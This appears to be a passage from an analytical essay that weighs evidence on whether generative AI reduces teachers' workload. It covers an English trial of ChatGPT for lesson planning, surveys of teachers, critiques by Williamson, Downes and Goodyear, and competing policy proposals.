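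The main evidence on the other side comes from a randomised trial in England, *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024), in which secondary science teachers who used generative AI spent 31% less time planning lessons and resources. The OECD (2026) cites this figure in its *Digital Education Outlook*. The trial involved 259 teachers of Years 7 and 8 in 68 schools. For ten weeks in the summer term of 2024, one group of schools asked these teachers to prepare science lessons with ChatGPT and gave them an online guide, while teachers in the other schools agreed to avoid generative AI for the same lessons. In weeks six to ten, the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week on preparation and the comparison group spent 81.5 minutes.

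*Using ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, a summary by NFER, the research foundation that ran the trial, reports that teachers were spending about two hours a week on these lessons at the start. Planning time therefore seems to have fallen by about a third even without AI, perhaps because the summer term is different. Without a comparison group, ChatGPT would have appeared to halve the work.

The result is solid but narrow. It excludes the first five weeks, when teachers were still learning to use the tool. Teachers used ChatGPT for only about a third of their lessons, usually for a single activity such as a quiz. They used the free version available then, ChatGPT 3.5, which is far weaker than today's models, so a new trial might well find a larger saving.

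A panel of science teachers who did not know the study's purpose found no difference in quality between the two groups' resources. But fewer teachers than expected sent in their materials, and those who did probably chose their best. The trial also did not test whether pupils learned more, and *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, a page by the Education Endowment Foundation, which helped fund the trial, gives no figure for pupil progress.

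Teachers who were less confident in their knowledge of science were more likely to save time, but the reason is unclear. ChatGPT may have supplied explanations they would otherwise have had to look up, as a good assistant should. These teachers may also have checked its output less thoroughly because they were less able to spot its mistakes.

Teachers in England work nearly 50 hours a week, according to *Teacher and leader workload rates remain high* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026), so twenty-five minutes is less than 1% of their week. However, the teachers in the trial taught these classes for only about five hours a week. At the same rate, the saving across twenty hours of lessons would be about an hour and forty minutes. The trial didn't test this, and lessons in other subjects may be easier or harder to prepare with a chatbot.

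### Where the saved time goes

Teachers who plan faster with AI may still work the same hours. Kenney (2026), in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*, reports on a poll of 1,033 teachers that YouGov carried out in June 2026 for BETT, an educational technology trade show. Illingworth (2026), in *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It*, gives fuller figures for the teachers who use AI. While 51% said it had reduced their workload, only 35% said they worked fewer hours, 55% worked the same hours and 4% worked more. Illingworth points out that teachers' answers about workload describe how the week felt, not how long they worked.

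The trial suggests that many teachers spent some of the time they saved on other planning, marking or administration, although some reduced their overall workload. Williamson and colleagues expected the software to create new tasks, but these teachers mostly seem to have filled the time with existing ones. In the poll, nearly nine times as many AI users reported shorter hours as longer ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI usually adds to teachers' work. However, the poll relied on teachers' own impressions, and an edtech trade show paid for it.

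National figures offer no more support for Khan Academy's promise. In the National Education Union's *State of education* survey of February 2026, 76% of teachers in English state schools used AI tools in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. Yet Chantler-Hicks reports that workload in the government's annual survey remained stable in 2026. AI use spread rapidly without a visible fall in the working week, although hours might have risen without it.

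Interviews help explain why teachers' experiences differ so much. Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Relief or displacement?*, spoke to 22 teachers in a large American school district that encouraged the use of AI. One middle school teacher described teaching as an "80 hour week" job and wanted help with the bureaucratic parts. Another said that having a "thought partner" had greatly reduced her stress. But a primary teacher gave up on the tool when she had to keep rewriting her request. A social studies teacher had to describe each graph in words before the AI could write a test question about it, and then had to edit the question heavily. Newer models can read images, so teachers probably no longer need to describe the graphs.

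The district's head of educational technology helped recruit the teachers, and nearly all of them had tried AI, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. The interviews are better evidence of what makes AI useful than of how many teachers find it useful. Checking AI output is most burdensome when a small mistake ruins the result. Joann Purcell, a maths teacher near Chicago, said in Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026) that if she has to hunt for errors in AI-written questions, "I might as well just write the question myself".

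### Who makes the judgment

Williamson's other worry is about teachers' professional judgment, and it would remain even if AI saved every teacher an hour a day. In a November 2024 talk in the Netherlands, published by the National Education Policy Center as *Critical Keywords of AI in Education* (2024), he argued that schools which let software measure pupils and recommend their next steps are outsourcing that judgment as well as buying a service. He drew on Carlo Perrotta, who describes a best case in which teachers constantly watch for mistakes and bias in the software's classifications. In Perrotta's worst case, several systems work together in the background and teachers can no longer exercise judgment at all.

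So far, most teachers do not use chatbots this way. In the union's survey, 61% used AI to create resources but only 7% used it for marking. Several teachers interviewed by Dangol and colleagues insisted on reviewing whatever the AI produced, and one called it "a starting point" for writing tests and feedback. Even so, some felt uneasy about what they were giving up. A high school teacher with more than a decade of experience asked, "If AI's doing all this work, then what am I doing?"

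Williamson also feared that lesson plans made "at the push of a button" would become standardised. The English trial offers some evidence against this, because nearly half of the teachers who used ChatGPT agreed that it supported creative and tailored teaching. One used it to simplify the school's existing materials for a low-attaining class. But those teachers chose when to use the tool and what to keep, so a school that required everyone to use generated lessons might get a different result.

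The better evidence for Williamson's worry comes from platforms that schools impose. In *AI in schools and colleges*, an essay for the National Education Union, Ken Jones describes Louise Couceiro, Rebecca Eynon and Laura Hakimi's study of a widely used maths platform. They found that classroom life came to centre on completing tasks, with less attention to how well pupils understood them. Jones adds that such systems produce data that managers can use to compare teachers. A score that the head teacher also sees is harder for a teacher to ignore than a chatbot's bad suggestion.

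### Is the criticism about AI at all?

In February 2024 Williamson published a list of 21 arguments about AI in education. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, answered them one by one (Downes, 2024). He thought most of them were objections to commercialism, bad teaching methods and prejudice, which already existed in schools and had "nothing to do with AI".

Williamson had warned that private companies were working their way into the everyday running of public education. Downes agreed that dependence on commercial providers is a problem, but pointed out that schools could run open-source AI on hardware they own. He also saw privacy and bias as serious problems, but ones that removing AI would not solve. He wrote that work "moves" rather than simply being replaced by automation. He was willing to see teachers' autonomy reduced in some cases, such as when pupils can check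 a sum with a calculator or the size of a lake in an atlas instead of taking a teacher's word for it.

Downes is right that many of the arguments would apply to any product from the same companies. His point is useful because it suggests better contracts or public alternatives as a remedy, rather than avoiding AI. But schools in 2024 were mostly deciding whether to buy commercial products, and few had the staff to run their own models. Most therefore had to consider the seller's terms as part of any decision about AI.

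Downes is less convincing on whether AI benefits pupils. When Williamson complained of unproven benefits, Downes replied that very little in education has proven benefits, and that AI had shown its abilities in chess, translation and software writing. Those abilities are real and have improved greatly since, but they don't show that pupils learn more. He also dismissed the fear that AI would weaken pupils' thinking as only something that "could" happen. Later evidence gives that fear some support. The OECD's outlook describes a field experiment in Türkiye in which access to GPT-4 improved students' performance by 48%, or by 127% with a version designed for tutoring. Once access ended, students performed 17% worse. The OECD warns against particular uses of AI rather than AI in general, concluding that generative AI can undermine learning unless its designers build it to develop skills.

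### A complaint from inside educational technology

Peter Goodyear had worked in educational technology for 43 years when he wrote *An education in educational technology* (2023), an invited editorial for the *Australasian Journal of Educational Technology*. He called research on companies that profit from schools "excellent, timely scholarship", cited Williamson's work as an example and wanted more of it. But he objected that critical writers use "EdTech" for so many groups that it is hard to distinguish "an enthusiastic teacher of physics" from "a snake-oil salesman from Silicon Valley". They apply the word to investors and salespeople, but also to researchers who test new tools, staff who help colleagues to use them, and anyone who writes about technology without calling themselves critical.

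Goodyear objected, for example, to a 2020 editorial by Selwyn and others that suggested designers should take time to think about whom their products might harm. He called the implication that they don't do this "gratuitously inaccurate and insulting". He also quoted Macgilchrist's description of edtech as a process that builds norms of race, gender and class into everyday schooling. He didn't consider this wrong, but found it "insufficiently nuanced" because it hides the people who work against those norms. He added that researchers on AI in education were already criticising their own field in the 1980s, long before critical writers became excited about ChatGPT.

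Goodyear described his data as mainly anecdotal, and a handful of quotations cannot show how common the attitude is. He also reported evidence for the other side, a review of 503 articles from three leading journals, including *Learning, Media and Technology*, which found that 65% used no explicit theory or were vague about it. Still, his distinction between those who sell technology and those who study or support its use is fair, and critical researchers lose nothing by observing it. Macgilchrist had herself expressed unease in 2021 about criticism that only finds fault.

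The next issue of *Learning, Media and Technology* after the 2023 editorial partly answered Goodyear's complaint, although nobody wrote it as a reply. It was a special issue on how the public might help shape the technical systems used in education. The guest editors cited the 2023 editorial partly for the possibility that such systems could be "designed otherwise". They had expected new theory, and were surprised by how many of the thirteen papers described attempts to help people understand and experiment with the systems. In one, high school students built their own data models and used them to discuss AI. In another, researchers tried participatory design at two elementary schools.

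The contributors disagreed on how to involve the public. One group proposed forums in which people with different kinds of expertise discuss an automated system without having to reach a consensus. Another group thought such forums too limited and wanted more room for open dissent, but tested the idea only on a hypothetical case about evaluating teachers in Texas. The issue shows that critical researchers did more than find fault, but it contains little evidence that their methods change what schools buy.

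In 2024 the journal's editors identified a gap in their field. They received many studies of inequality built into schools or software, but surprisingly few of the bias that emerges when people use a product differently from how its designers imagined. They praised research on low-income families in India who used commercial learning apps at home, which found details that inspecting the software alone would not have revealed. One girl had worked hard at school to make her teachers proud. When she realised that nobody at the app company cared whether she learned, she began to care less too. Other girls borrowed their brothers' phones to attend lessons.

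The admission supports a criticism that Selwyn made in 2010 and Goodyear accepted, that researchers know too little about what people actually do with educational technology. But the editors were asking for close observation of everyday use, and they said that comparing an experimental group with a control group was not the goal. That is a reasonable choice for a journal with its interests, though it means researchers have to look elsewhere to find out whether AI reduces teachers' work, one of the field's central questions. Observation alone could not have separated the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the summer term.

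### Pause, or expand

*Time for a Pause* goes further than most criticism of edtech by making recommendations for each level of American government. Williamson and colleagues want policymakers to prohibit schools from adopting AI applications until regulation is in place. Each state would set up an independent body to approve digital products before schools use them and review them periodically afterwards. The brief also proposes smaller classes and fewer demands for data, so that schools feel less need for the software.

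Their best reason for acting early is that software is very hard to remove once a school depends on it, a point Selwyn and colleagues had already made about older systems. Cost is another reason. Khan Academy was charging districts $60 a year for each student who used Khanmigo, or $60,000 for a school of 1,000.

The proposed test for approval is very strict, though. Before using technology whose workings regulators cannot inspect, schools would have to show that it was the only way to achieve a valid purpose and that it improved on existing practice. ChatGPT would fail this test as a tool for writing quizzes, since teachers can write quizzes themselves. Applied literally, the rule would forbid the use that saved science teachers 25 minutes a week with no detectable loss of quality. The rule makes much more sense for software that labels pupils "at risk" or decides what they may study, because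 a hidden mistake there can do lasting damage.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, takes nearly the opposite view. According to Jones, a critic, it sees AI as a chance to "reimagine the state", including education. Teachers would become "mentors and learning designers", with AI assistants helping them to give feedback and adapt lessons. Jones mentions that the institute has received more than £200 million from the founder of the technology company Oracle. This is a good reason to check the institute's claims, but it does not refute them. Many pupils who need individual help do not get it, and a pause does not help them unless governments also pay for more teachers.

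England has moved closer to the institute's position than to Williamson's. The Department for Education awarded a £3 million contract for a store of official teaching materials that companies can use to train AI, and in 2026 it invited companies to develop tutoring tools, especially for disadvantaged pupils. Williamson calls this approach "automated austerity schooling", meaning that governments use technology to treat shortages and overwork caused by years of low funding. When the union asked teachers about AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils, 14% supported the plan, 49% opposed it and 36% had no view. The survey took place within weeks of the announcement, before teachers could have seen the results of any trial.

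A pause on buying would leave much of the problem untouched, because teachers and pupils have adopted chatbots on their own. Schools need rules for the AI already in use, whether or not they buy more. In the union's survey, 49% of teachers said their school had no AI policy, and 66% said it had none for pupils, the same figure as in 2025. Such gaps can lead to disputes, and Williamson describes one in his talk. An American family took legal action after a teacher penalised their child for using AI in an assignment, and argued that the school had no AI policy at the time.

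The OECD's recommendations fall between the two positions. Pupils should first learn to think independently without generative AI, then use tools designed for education, and only later use general chatbots. The OECD also wants governments to support research and develop tools with teachers. In a separate post, it says that AI should "assist professional judgment, not replace it" and that machines should not make high-stakes educational decisions on their own. Williamson could accept most of that. He and the OECD disagree mainly about whether schools should wait for proper safeguards or adopt AI while governments are still working on them.

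Jones wants teachers to start without waiting for either. He suggests they carry out "technological audits" of their workplaces, judging each AI tool by educational criteria. He also recommends *Learning, Media and Technology* to union members as "an essential reference point". If teachers published their audits, these could also provide some of the close observation of everyday use that the journal's editors said was missing.
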